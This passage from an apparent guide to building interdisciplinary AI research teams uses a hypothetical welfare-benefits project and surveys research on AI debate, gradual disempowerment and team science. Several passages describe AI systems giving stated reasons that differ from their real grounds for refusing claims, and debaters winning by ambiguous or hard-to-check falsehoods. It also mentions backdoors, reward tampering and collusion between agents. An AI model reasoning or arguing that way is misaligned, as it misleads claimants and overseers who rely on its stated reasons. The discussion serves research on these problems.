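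The case for a mixed team is weak for the sequential tasks. The engineer needs an accurate summary of the welfare rules, but he could commission one from a lawyer who never joins the project. The lawyer who judges the letters needs a set of them and an explanation of how the agents produced them. A mixed team might make these exchanges more pleasant and catch some mistakes, but a good specification and a few phone calls would provide most of those benefits at lower cost.

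The contestability test is different. Suppose the lawyer proposes that a decision is contestable if the letter gives a reason that the claimant could rebut with evidence. The computer scientists test this with an experiment. The agent has refused a claim, and the letter gives the reason as an income $40 a month over the limit, so they reduce the income in the file by $100 and run the agent again. It still refuses the claim, so a claimant who had sent in payslips to prove the lower income would also have been refused.

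The lawyer now has to change her definition, because the letter met it without helping the claimant. She decides that a letter must state every ground that would be enough for refusal, so the computer scientists need a new experiment that searches for hidden grounds instead of checking the one in the letter. Meanwhile, the sociologist reports that most of the people she interviewed never wrote an appeal, but phoned the office and asked someone to look again. A test based on letters misses these calls, so the engineer adds a phone line to the simulated office, and the lawyer has to work out whether a phone call to an agent counts as a request for review.

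Separate groups could do this in theory, but it would take longer. If the definition and the experiment need six rounds, and each group takes three months to fit in the other's request, the exchange lasts 18 months. A mixed team that completes each round in two weeks needs 12 weeks. Separate groups would probably stop after the first round and publish an untested definition, or a test of something that lawyers would not consider an appeal.

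The reciprocal tasks take 156 of the 288 person-months, or just over half, so the project needs a mixed team for only part of its work. It needs one only because of the contestability test and the redesign that follows from it. Without them, a workshop and a shared website would be enough to connect the remaining tasks.

Sorting tasks this way is less reliable than a table makes it look. Work that seems sequential in a proposal can become reciprocal later, for instance if the engineer discovers that the welfare rules contradict one another and has to keep going back to the lawyer. It helps to ask each person what a colleague could discover that would make them redo their part. If nobody can think of anything, they probably don't need to be on the same team. If someone gives a specific answer, the two of them should try a small version of the task together before committing four years to it.

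### The case for keeping groups apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give several arguments for keeping groups separate even when a question crosses disciplines, although they favour more bridging. They were writing about AI safety and AI ethics, not about technical and social researchers, but most of the reasoning applies to both pairs.

One argument against a mixed team is that separate researchers can produce independent findings. If computer scientists find that agents give misleading reasons for refusals, and a sociologist who has never heard of their work finds that claimants can't make sense of the letters, each result supports the other. When a team shares its ideas early, its members also pick up each other's mistakes. If the sociologist already knows what the computer scientists found, she may ask leading questions without meaning to.

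A forced synthesis can also be worse than either of its sources. The lawyer and the computer scientists might agree on a "contestability score" from 0 to 100 because everyone wants a joint publication. If she uses "contestability" to mean a legal right and they use it to mean a statistical property of the agent, the score would measure neither.

Separation also reduces friction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers who stay out of the other field's disputes avoid divisive arguments about values, can protect their funding from political polarisation, and can focus on concrete milestones. Groups that share a venue but not a research agenda can still form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators.

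In reply, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that separation also has drawbacks, which are harder to see. Researchers in one field reinvent the other's concepts without citing or learning from its work. Problems that span both fields may go unstudied. People who never engage with the other side's actual positions keep crude ideas about them, such as that everyone in AI safety cares mainly about the distant future or that everyone in AI ethics denies that AI systems are capable. Each side can then mention the other's concerns for show without changing its own methods.

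These are arguments rather than measurements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted how rarely papers connect the two fields, but nobody can tell from that count how much work was duplicated or which problems were missed. They distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and argue only for bridging problems. So the six people on the welfare project could disagree about whether loss of control or discrimination is the greater danger and still run the contestability test together.

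The two drawbacks of separation need different remedies. A computer scientist can avoid most reinvention by reading the legal literature and asking a lawyer to comment on a draft, which takes much less effort than forming a joint team. Reading won't help with a problem that neither field has worked on, such as whether a stated reason that didn't cause a refusal still satisfies the duty to give reasons. The answer depends on what agents do and on what the duty is for, and each affects how researchers should study the other. The argument for bridging is strongest in cases of reciprocal dependence like this one.

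The welfare project can also keep some of the advantages of separation. The sociologist could finish her first round of interviews and write down what she thinks they mean before the computer scientists show her any results. The political scientist could do the same with the appeal statistics. This would slow the project very little, since both tasks are pooled and neither person needs the others' results to begin.

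## Choosing a problem that both sides need solved

Even when a question needs a mixed team, some members may not care about the answer. The welfare project's software engineer could spend years building a simulated office for a question that interests only the lawyer, and he would probably leave when a better offer came.

Many universities, governments and funders now want scientists to organise their work around shared problems instead of disciplines, as Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) note in *Making problems*. The reasoning is that people who need the same answer will take the time to learn each other's methods, while people who don't will divide the tasks and exchange results at the end.

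The evidence for choosing a problem that both sides need solved is thin. Studies of teams, mostly teams outside science, link a shared understanding of goals to better performance. But a goal such as "finish the report by June" is not a research question. The support for choosing a shared question comes mostly from case studies, often written by members of the team. These studies can't rule out that a team came to see its problem as shared because the project was going well.

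### A four-part test

A team can check a research question against four conditions before applying for funding. The conditions are a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured whether projects that meet them do better.

1. Neither side can answer the question alone. A question that involves only pooled or sequential tasks fails this condition.
2. Each side can publish its part. The computer scientists need papers that a machine-learning conference would accept, and the lawyer needs articles that a law journal would accept. Otherwise, one side pays for the project with its career.
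3. Some decision depends on the answer. The team should be able to name who will decide, roughly when, and which result would change their mind.
4. Both sides wrote the question. Commenting on a finished draft doesn't count. Each side should be able to point to something in the question that would be missing or different without it.

The first two conditions conflict, because work that each side can publish separately is often work that each side can do separately. A good question leads to a joint result that neither side could reach alone, and to by-products that each can publish in its own field. For the welfare project, the joint result might be a test of whether claimants can contest an agent's decision. The by-products might be a method for finding an agent's hidden grounds for refusal and an article on the duty to give reasons.

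### A question from the machine-learning side

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) asks psychologists, economists, political scientists and others for help with a problem in training AI. Developers often train a system on people's judgements of its answers, but people have biases and may know too little to judge well. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers, a person picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that lying will lose because the opponent can expose it. But if judges fall for clever falsehoods, the same training will teach the systems to lie well.

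Whether debate works therefore depends partly on the judges. AI systems in 2019 couldn't argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed that people play the debaters. In their prototype, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one lied about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles the debaters drew and a single pixel each revealed at the end. The honest debater won most of the informal games. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast, while an AI might not. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to help them design experiments without such flaws.

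They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. These were a handful of games among colleagues, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

The proposal meets two of the four conditions. Machine-learning researchers lacked the skills to run these experiments well, and psychologists had no reason to invent this game. A decision also depended on the result, because evidence that judges are easy to fool would give developers time to change the method or drop it. Publication is less certain. A psychologist could publish a study of how people judge arguments, but a journal might find an experiment that imitates future AI systems odd.

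The proposal's greatest weakness is that Irving and Askell had already decided what the experiments were for when they invited social scientists to help design them. They listed seven questions, such as whether people who judge well on one subject also do so on others, and whether training improves their judgement. All seven are about getting better human judgements for training AI. Irving and Askell talked to many social scientists while writing, and admitted that they couldn't specify every experiment they needed because they lacked experience outside machine learning.

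### What followed the 2019 proposal

The proposal led to useful experiments but few jobs. OpenAI announced the paper in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) and said there that it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time. In the second half of that year, an OpenAI team looked for ways for people to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves, according to *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues.

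*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, summarises two serious flaws the team found. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, or by making an argument whose flaw was too hard to find. The team proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. So experiments with people had changed the design of a technical method, as Irving and Askell had hoped.

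*Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a forum post by a computational cognitive scientist, describes the job market that followed. The writer was close to an ideal recruit, having run experiments with thousands of people and worked with computer scientists on AI, but estimated that there were between zero and two such jobs a year. An applicant for one of them, at DeepMind, told the writer that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research with human participants.

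The writer also didn't want to run experiments that copied an AI training method as closely as possible. They sounded "*not fun*" because they weren't really about understanding how people work, which was why the writer had gone into psychology. This is one person's account, and the shortage of jobs may have had more to do with companies' budgets than with the question. But it shows that an important question can still fail to attract the people needed to answer it.

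Irving later moved to DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2025, Irving posted the institute's cognitive science agenda, which includes problems inspired by the 2019 paper. Some of the human experiments it calls for are still follow-ups to the early work. For example, nobody has confirmed with human debaters that cross-examination helps, and a newer form of debate intended to deal with the hard-to-find flaws has not been tested empirically. In a comment on a discussion forum, Irving wrote that later experiments had been too small or too weak to detect the problem of hard-to-find flaws.

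There is now more money for this work. The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The recipients include economists and cognitive scientists, but this doesn't show how many projects have both technical and social researchers on the team.

Cognitive scientists have also begun to pose the research questions. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at a 2026 conference, say that their field has so far had a limited role in shaping the most advanced AI systems. They still ask how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, but also how talking to AI changes people's values, and whether those values are stable enough to be a training target. A psychologist could spend a career studying those questions. Irving also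 co-wrote, with several of the same people, *AI alignment is a human problem*, which sets out a research programme on the weaknesses of human supervision, such as limited attention and disagreement over values. About seven years passed between technical researchers asking for help and the two groups writing an agenda together.

### A question too broad for one team

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and others argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and officials. If AI takes over more of those roles, companies and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want. A loss in one area can speed up losses in others, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers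 use their wealth to influence the law.

This is a theoretical argument about whole societies, and it is too broad to pass the four-part test. No single project could establish whether it is true, and nobody is waiting for a yes or no before making a particular decision. Some of its narrower claims would suit a mixed team:

- Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI even when their staff would rather keep them. Technical researchers could measure which decisions an agent can make reliably and at what cost. Social researchers could compare organisations under more and less competitive pressure, and ask managers why they handed the decisions over.
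- People who officially supervise AI gradually stop influencing what it does. Technical researchers could plant errors in an agent's recommendations, and social researchers could study how officials respond and what happens to those who object.
- People find it harder to challenge an institution once AI makes its decisions. The welfare project is a test of this claim.

To test the claim about supervision, suppose the computer scientists have an agent make 200 recommendations on invented benefit claims, 20 of them deliberately wrong. If caseworkers overturn 18 of the 20, they are supervising the agent, but if they overturn three, they are mostly approving what it does. The sociologist might then discover that the caseworkers noticed most of the errors but had a quota to meet and had to explain every disagreement in writing. The computer scientists couldn't have learned this from the count,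 though the sociologist would still need their planted errors to know how many mistakes got through.

Other claims don't need both sides. Historians and political scientists can study states that live on oil revenue to learn whether governments respond less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Testing the claim that losses in one area speed up losses in others would take decades of data on several institutions, so that claim is a poor choice for a project with six people and four years.

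It is unclear how far mixed teams have adopted any of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still list it as an open question how AI safety and AI ethics researchers could treat biased algorithms now and loss of control later as parts of the same loss of human agency. Only six of the papers they classed as engaging with or integrating the other field addressed whether many individually safe AI systems would be safe together.

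### A question that changed as the team disagreed

Moats and colleagues describe a project whose members rewrote their question several times. It began in spring 2020, when Moats, a sociologist of technology, received a small grant to visit Leiden University, where specialists map science by analysing publication data. An anthropologist soon joined them, followed later by a philosopher of technology and another researcher who studied science as a social activity. The group wanted to map the field of AI ethics.

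The group first disagreed over the word "interdisciplinarity". Moats suggested that AI's problems might come from unequal collaboration between disciplines, and that publication data could reveal this inequality. His colleagues replied that a field can mix disciplines without collaboration between them, as when a computer scientist writes about the ethics of her own work. The group then asked what kinds of mixing there were, instead of looking for only one.

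They then had to decide which papers belonged to the field. A search for papers from 2000 to 2019 that mentioned both artificial intelligence and ethics found only 1,287. A method based on citations produced a group of 1,743, but Moats thought it left out some kinds of contact between disciplines, such as direct collaboration. They finally assigned points to the words on two lists and kept papers that scored at least five on each list. A paper that mentions "robot" (three points), "automation" (two), "trust" (three) and "bias" (two) qualifies without using the word "ethics". This method found 5,455 papers, including more about specific uses of AI, so the choice of search terms affected whose work counted as part of the field.

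The next argument began when Moats said he couldn't make a working map of the data, and a colleague asked what he meant by "works". Moats had mapped disputes on social media, so he expected to see opposing camps. His Leiden colleagues used maps to look for broad patterns. The anthropologist, who wouldn't normally have been at such a technical meeting, asked whether they were looking for harmony. They agreed to use the maps to start conversations among AI ethics researchers.

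Those conversations also went differently than planned. The team showed the maps to two groups of five to seven people, one on criminal justice and one on radiology, and the participants mostly complained about what was missing. They also disagreed about whether a mixed group should define its terms at the start or leave them open. By then, besides describing the field, the team wanted to know how a picture could help people from different disciplines have a useful argument.

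The project clearly meets the condition that both sides write the question. It also needed both kinds of researcher, since nobody could read 5,455 papers closely or tell from a map what the contacts between disciplines amounted to. The members published their reflections in a journal on science and society, but that isn't evidence that the data specialists got a paper their own field would value. The project's weakest point is that no decision depended on the answer. This left the team free to change the question, but nothing forced them to reach an answer.

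The study shows that disagreement can improve a question, but not that it usually does. The project's members studied themselves. At the end, each listed the moments when the project changed direction and what had caused the change, partly to test a philosopher's theory that new problems arise from tension between disciplines. They were therefore likely to notice the tensions that had been productive. For most of them, it was also a part-time project without deadlines, and they say it wasn't typical of work on AI ethics.

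A team's question can also change without anyone noticing. Moats and colleagues cite earlier work on how AI projects drift, and give the example of a plan to improve access to government services that becomes a plan to get more clicks on a government web page. A team that writes down its question and revisits it after each disagreement is more likely to notice such a change.

### Where to look for shared problems

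Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified seven kinds of risk that both AI safety and AI ethics researchers study. These two groups aren't the same as technical and social researchers, but the list is a useful place to look for questions.

| Problem | Emphasis in AI ethics papers | Emphasis in AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | Whether people get an explanation they can act on | How to understand, monitor and control a model from the inside |
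| Poorly specified systems | Breakdowns in communication between people and AI | Whether developers specified the right behaviour |
| Unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and capabilities that nobody can control |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Keeping systems robust and reliable throughout their use |
| Secrecy about training data | Where the data came from, and whether it is illegal or abusive | How the data affects what a model can do and what it memorises |
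| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether it still performs well |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, attacks on a model's safeguards | Attacks on a model's safeguards and its training data |

One of the two researchers sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the sorting independently. The table also shows that people who work on the same topic can be asking different questions. Of two people working on "transparency", one may want a letter that a claimant can understand while the other wants a map of a network's internal computations, and neither needs what the other is making.

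Other problems appear mostly on one side. The ethics papers cover racial disparity, facial recognition, environmental harm, algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people have no way to challenge. The safety papers cover catastrophic risk, backdoors in models, agents that tamper with their own reward signals, self-improving systems, collusion between agents, and unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes down aren't the ones that produced its answer.

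A good joint question can connect two of these problems, one from each field. The welfare project combines lack of recourse, which ethics researchers have studied, with unfaithful reasoning, which safety researchers have studied. For example, a claimant's payslips may disprove the agent's stated reason for refusing a claim, but the agent still refuses it, and the harm to the claimant comes from both problems together.

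Conflicts between safeguards can also provide a shared problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to findings that methods for reducing toxic text can make a model biased against marginalised groups, and they call for research on how protections from the two fields interact and who is harmed when they clash. Such a problem could pass the four-part test if a developer were deciding whether to release a particular filter. Technical researchers would measure what the filter blocks, social researchers would study how this affects the people whose speech it blocks, and the developer would have a reason to wait for the result.

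### Rewriting the welfare question

The original question was whether giving welfare decisions to AI agents weakens citizens' power to contest those decisions. Answering it requires both sides, but it doesn't specify a decision, and the computer scientists could reasonably see it as a political question for which they provide the technical tools.

To rewrite it, each of the six could first write down the result they would most like to have at the end of the project. The computer scientists might want to know whether an agent's stated reasons match the real causes of its decisions. The lawyer might want to know whether the letters meet the duty to give reasons, and the sociologist what people do after a refusal. The political scientist might want to know whether agencies correct fewer mistakes after they automate. All four interests can fit into one question:

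*When a welfare agency wrongly refuses a claim, is the claimant less likely to get the refusal reversed if an AI agent made the decision than if a caseworker did, and does requiring a caseworker to approve each refusal remove the difference?*

Neither side can answer this alone. The team invents the claims in the simulated office and so knows which refusals are wrong, but the lawyer has to work out the correct decision under the rules, and the sociologist has to make sure that the simulated claimants respond as real ones do. The computer scientists can publish a test of whether agents' stated reasons are the real ones. The lawyer can publish an article on what the duty to give reasons requires of an agent, and the sociologist and political scientist can publish their studies of claimants and appeals.

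An agency has to decide, say in the project's third year, whether agents may refuse claims without a caseworker's approval. Suppose that of every 100 wrongly refused claimants, 40 get a reversal when a caseworker made the decision, 25 when an agent made it, and 38 when an agent made it and a caseworker approved it. That would be a good reason to require approval. If the figures were 40, 55 and 56, the agents would be doing better than the caseworkers and approval would add very little. The team should tell the agency beforehand that either result is possible and agree with it on how large a difference would matter.

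The new question is narrower than the old one. It leaves out people who never apply because they expect a refusal, and answering it won't show whether the state as a whole has become less accountable to its citizens. It may also need another revision, because the word "reversed" implies that people want the original decision changed. If the sociologist finds that many people abandon their appeals and submit new claims instead, the six will have to decide whether a successful new claim counts.

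## Assembling the team and agreeing how it will work

Answering the welfare question takes six people, but usually one or two people have an idea and then look for the rest. Suppose the lawyer and one of the computer scientists drafted the question together. They still have to find four colleagues, and all six have to agree on how they will work.

### Finding partners

Researchers mostly find collaborators through personal contacts, recommendations and chance conversations at conferences, according to the National Academies committee. This makes an interdisciplinary team harder to assemble, because most of a computer scientist's contacts are other computer scientists.

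Organised meetings can help a little. In early 2012 Harvard offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of advanced medical imaging, a field that needs both people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, where Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned 402 participants to breakout rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes half the room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around and talked to them, and then they swapped. Each poster described what the researcher wanted to know, why it mattered, and what the research needed to succeed. Everyone later received a booklet of all the posters with contact details, so pairs in the same room differed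 from other pairs mainly in having had the chance to talk.

Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of the pairs who came on the same night but were in different rooms. That is a 75% increase, but a small one in absolute terms, since 19 pairs from the same room applied together and about 11 would have done so anyway. The estimate is also imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but the standard error in their main table implies an interval that includes zero.

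The meetings mostly helped people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology. Among pairs in the same area, sharing a room raised the rate of joint applications from 0.35% to 0.94%. Boudreau and colleagues found no clear effect on pairs from different areas. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had and hadn't shared a room.

The results changed over the following years. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, tracked the publications from 2013 to 2018 of 306 participants who had worn badges recording their face-to-face contact at the events. They estimated that talking at the event led to about 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped and about one fewer for pairs in the same area, but made no meaningful difference for pairs with no overlap. Pairs with partly overlapping research interests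 also picked up more of each other's topics.

The estimate for partly overlapping pairs is uncertain because it rests on only about 300 pairs, and its confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers. The difference between these pairs and the same-area pairs is somewhat more certain. Averaged across all pairs, sharing a room did not change the number of joint papers.

All the participants were life scientists. A welfare lawyer and a software engineer have much less in common than a neurologist and a cancer specialist, so an open networking evening probably wouldn't help them much. The welfare project's founders would do better to invite people who already share part of the topic, such as sociologists who have studied automated decisions or engineers who have built systems for public agencies. The three poster questions would work well at that kind of meeting.

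Interviews can then show whether a candidate suits the project. The National Academies committee suggests asking candidates about their working style and values as well as their expertise, and being clear from the start about roles and time. A short trial task also helps. In the residential labs that Hawk and colleagues tested, facilitators told participants to "vote with their feet" and move between ideas and teams for the first three days, so that nobody committed too early.

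In a mixed AI team, the typical mistake at this stage is to bring in social researchers only to comment on finished work. The computer scientists might build the simulated welfare office, test agents in it for two years, and then ask the sociologist for a section on social implications. Her finding about phone calls would come too late, because no money would be left to rebuild the office. The reverse happens too, when lawyers design a whole study and then hire an engineer to "do the AI part". The founders can avoid both mistakes by naming people from each side in the grant application and paying them from the first month.

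### Fixing the size

Doubling a team's size more than quadruples the number of working relationships to maintain. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six people make 15 pairs and twelve make 66.

If every pair needs half an hour of conversation a week, each member of a team of six spends two and a half hours a week on it, and each member of a team of twelve spends five and a half. Cummings and others found that extra members add less to mixed groups, and these hours may be part of the reason.

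Not every pair has to talk every week. The political scientist can count appeals for months without speaking to the engineer. A team of twelve could also split into two groups of six and appoint one person in each to keep the groups in touch. That reduces the number of pairs who need to talk from 66 to 31, with 15 in each group and one between them. But if one group contains the technical researchers and the other the social researchers, all communication between the disciplines goes through two people. Researchers who study teams outside science call such divisions faultlines and find that teams with stronger ones have more conflict, share less information and perform worse. A team that must split should put both kinds of researcher in each group.

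A bigger team can take on more tasks. Publication records suggest that large teams tend to advance existing ideas quickly, while small ones produce more novel work that takes longer to have an impact. These are correlations, and a team's size may depend on the kind of problem it chose. For the welfare project, the task table is a better guide to team size than any general rule. It lists work for six people, and a seventh should join only if a task needs skills that none of the six has.

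Adding members late can also reduce a team's impact, and one analysis of citations found that the reduction was greater for small teams than for large ones. If the sociologist leaves in year two, the project files alone won't be enough for her replacement. The National Academies committee suggests assigning a colleague to help each new member settle in.

### Writing a charter

A team charter is a document that the members write together, ideally before they start work, about how they will behave and divide responsibilities. Some scientists call it a prenup. A charter for a research team should settle at least these points:

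- Who counts as an author, in what order names appear, and who may publish alone. Machine-learning papers usually put the main contributor first, while many law articles have a single author, so members may arrive with different expectations.
- Who can see, store and reuse the data, during the project and afterwards.
- Who has the final say on which questions, and what happens when the two sides disagree.
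- How someone leaves, including how much notice they give, what they hand over and what credit they keep.

The evidence for charters comes mostly from student teams. *Laying the Foundation for Successful Team Performance Trajectories* (Mathieu and Rapp, 2009) followed 32 teams of business students who competed in a simulated market. The teams wrote a charter about working together and a performance strategy for the game. Teams with good strategies beat teams with poor ones, and teams with both a good strategy and a good charter had the best sustained performance. The sample is small, and conscientious students might both write better charters and play better, so the study doesn't show that the charters caused the results.

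According to the National Academies committee, teams with charters tend to communicate better, try harder and be more satisfied, but a charter usually has no direct effect on performance. *Quality Charters or Quality Members?* (2017) proposes that a good charter works indirectly, because writing it makes members more committed to their shared task. If so, a charter that one person downloads and the others sign is probably of little use.

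The clearest reason to write a charter is to prevent predictable disputes. *Organizational change readiness for team science* (2026), a conceptual paper without new data, argues that written agreements on authorship and conflict remove ambiguity before it causes tension. These agreements help most with disputes about process, such as who does what by when. The National Academies committee recommends a facilitated discussion for disagreements about the research itself, and often an impartial outsider for personal conflicts.

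The welfare team's charter could fit into six lines:

1. *Question.* We are testing whether claimants are less likely to reverse a wrongful refusal when an AI agent made it, and whether a caseworker's approval removes the difference. We will review this wording every three months.
2. *Authorship.* Everyone who changes the design or interprets the results is an author of the joint paper. Each of us may lead papers for our own field, and shows the others a draft 30 days before submitting it.
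3. *Data.* We share the code and the invented claims from the first day. The sociologist keeps the interview recordings and gives the rest of us anonymised extracts.
4. *Decisions.* The lawyer decides what the law requires, and the computer scientists decide whether a test is technically sound. Any change to our definition of a contestable decision needs the support of at least two technical and two social researchers.
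5. *Time.* All six of us meet every Tuesday, and we hold a debrief after each round of testing.
6. *Leaving.* A member who leaves gives three months' notice, documents their work, and remains an author of any paper they have already helped to design.

The fourth line guards against what the National Academies committee calls disciplinary capture, in which one discipline makes most of the decisions and the others adapt. This can happen without bad intent. The engineer controls the simulated office, so he decides what it can record. If it records letters but not phone calls, the team ends up studying letters without having decided to.

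### Building a shared vocabulary

Some words cause trouble because team members from different fields use them to mean different things. The computer scientists use "agent" for a program that takes actions on its own, while the lawyer uses it for someone who has authority to act for another party and whose actions can bind that party. If the team writes that "the agency is responsible for its agent", the lawyer will read a legal conclusion into a sentence that a computer scientist meant as a description of the software. "Bias" may mean a systematic error in an estimate to the political scientist and unfair treatment to the sociologist.

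A common glossary reveals these differences. Where two meanings clash, the team can agree on one or choose another word, such as "AI system" for the program. Members can also teach one another the few concepts the project needs, and analogies help. The lawyer might compare an agent that writes a misleading refusal letter to a judge who decides first and looks for reasons afterwards.

Deeper disagreements, for instance about what counts as evidence, don't show up in a list of words. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, which runs workshops for teams from several disciplines, uses structured discussion to bring them out. A session for the welfare team could go like this:

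1. A facilitator writes a dozen short statements about research, such as "A result counts only if somebody else can repeat it."
2. Each member privately rates every statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The engineer gives this one a 5 and the sociologist gives it a 2.
3. The team discusses the statements on which ratings differ most. The sociologist explains that she can't repeat an interview with a person whose benefits have since been restored. The engineer says he mainly wants some way to catch mistakes.
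4. Everyone rates the statements again, and the team looks at what changed and what didn't.
5. The team writes down anything it can act on. Here, the sociologist agrees to let a second person code a fifth of the interviews independently, and the engineer agrees to accept that as a check.

The fourth step doesn't require everyone to agree. The engineer might still give the statement a 4, but he now knows why his colleague rated it differently.

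The evidence for these sessions is limited. The National Academies committee calls open dialogue about assumptions and disciplinary standards a "proven" way to foster integration, but cites only one study. It also describes a related workshop, which gave two half-days of collaboration training to university staff who had won seed money for interdisciplinary projects. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more ready to collaborate and showed more trust, but they were no clearer about their teams' roles, goals or processes. People may therefore leave a good discussion feeling closer without having settled who does what, which is a reason to write the charter as well.

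The risk for an interdisciplinary AI team is agreeing too quickly, as when everyone accepts a word like "transparency" that each discipline understands differently.

### Knowing the plan and knowing who knows what

A shared vocabulary helps a team build a shared mental model and a transactive memory system. A shared mental model is a similar understanding among members of the task and how they will do it together. A transactive memory system is a division of knowledge in which members know who knows what and rely on one another for it. The National Academies report links both closely to whether teams reach their objectives, although most of the evidence comes from teams outside science.

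With a shared mental model, all six would give roughly the same account of what happens after the agent refuses a claim and which test comes next. With a good transactive memory, the engineer knows that the lawyer understands tribunal rules and recognises when to ask her, so he doesn't need to learn them himself. A mixed team can't teach everyone everything, so it depends heavily on transactive memory.

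Knowing who holds a fact doesn't guarantee that it comes up in a meeting. Groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and to neglect what only one member knows. An AI team could spend most of an hour on language models inventing facts, which everyone has probably read about, while the sociologist never mentions that claimants are afraid to appeal because they think they might lose their housing benefit too. Asking members to write down their own points before a discussion makes this less likely, as does giving everyone a turn to speak.

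The team can check both with a five-minute exercise. Each member writes down the next three decisions the project faces and whom they would consult about each, then everyone compares lists. If the lawyer appears on nobody's list, either the project doesn't need her yet or the others don't know what she can do.

### Holding debriefs

In a debrief, a team discusses what happened in a recent piece of work and why, and agrees on what to change. Debriefing is the step with the strongest evidence. According to the National Academies committee, a 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that teams and individuals who debriefed performed about 25% better than those who didn't. A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur, which covered more studies, found a larger effect.

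Most of these studies were on teams outside science, in settings such as the military and health care, and the committee says that debriefing in science teams still needs research. Keiser and Arthur found that debriefs help most with complex, ambiguous tasks that provide no feedback of their own, which describes most research. Debriefs could therefore help research teams even though they have less feedback to learn from. A surgical team can often see within hours whether an operation went well, while a research team may wait a year for a reviewer's opinion. The 25% is an average across very different tasks and doesn't mean that a research team would produce a quarter more findings.

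Keiser and Arthur's results support a debrief format developed by the US Army, which covers what the team intended, what happened, what worked, what didn't (including near misses), and what the team wants to achieve next and how. After the first round of the contestability test, the welfare team's debrief might run as follows. The team intended to find out whether a claimant could rebut the reason in a refusal letter. Correcting the income made no difference. The simulated claims worked, but the lawyer's first definition didn't. The team nearly missed the problem with the definition, because only one computer scientist had thought to rerun the agent. Next time, the lawyer and that computer scientist will try to break each new definition before the engineer builds a test for it.

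Short debriefs seem to be enough, since teams did best in sessions of no more than 20 minutes. Teams also did better when they led the session themselves, especially if they had recordings or other records to review. An outside facilitator was more useful for individual tasks. The welfare team could use the agent's logs and letters as its record.

Debriefs only work if people admit mistakes, which takes psychological safety, the belief that asking a question or reporting an error won't bring ridicule or punishment. In a mixed AI team, people who worry about looking ignorant may be the least likely to speak. A lawyer who suspects that the test measures the wrong thing may assume she has misunderstood the software. It helps if the most senior technical researcher begins with a mistake of their own, and if everyone is invited. If the engineers review the code alone, they may conclude that the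 test ran correctly without learning that it tested something no claimant would do.

### Working at a distance

Mixed teams often have to work remotely, because the right lawyer and the right engineer may live in different cities. The National Academies committee reports a consensus that meeting in person makes science teams more effective, particularly when solving problems or building trust. A consensus is weaker evidence than a trial. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that finding partners may depend on face-to-face contact more than the later work does, though their experiment tested only how partners find each other.

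Scattered teams can still take the other steps. Debriefs improved performance in scattered teams as well as in those that met in person. Written discussion can help, because message boards give quieter members a chance to contribute. The committee suggests that scattered teams agree on how they will communicate, meet in person from time to time and give someone the job of coordinating between sites.

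The welfare project could save its travel money for the reciprocal tasks. All six might meet in person for three days when the contestability test begins and another three when it ends, and use video calls for the rounds in between.

A team that is only partly remote is riskier. If the three technical researchers share an office and the sociologist joins by video, they will settle small questions over lunch, such as how long a simulated claimant waits before giving up. Each choice seems too minor to report, but together they determine what the study can find. It helps to have a rule that no decision about the test counts until someone has written it in a shared log and the others have had two days to object.

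## Making shared documents and tools that each side can use

A log of decisions keeps the welfare team informed, but its six members also have to work on the same material. When a simulated claimant disputes a refusal, the engineer needs to know which fact to change before he runs the agent again, and the lawyer needs to know whether the claimant has made a valid request for review. A single page that both can use would save much of the explaining they would have to do at every meeting if they kept separate notes.

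Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for a document, dataset, form or concept that several groups use in their own ways while it stays recognisably the same thing.

### How a museum got trappers and biologists to cooperate

The term became widely known through Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, who studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for the building, the staff and the expeditions. She chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. The museum depended on people who wanted very different things:

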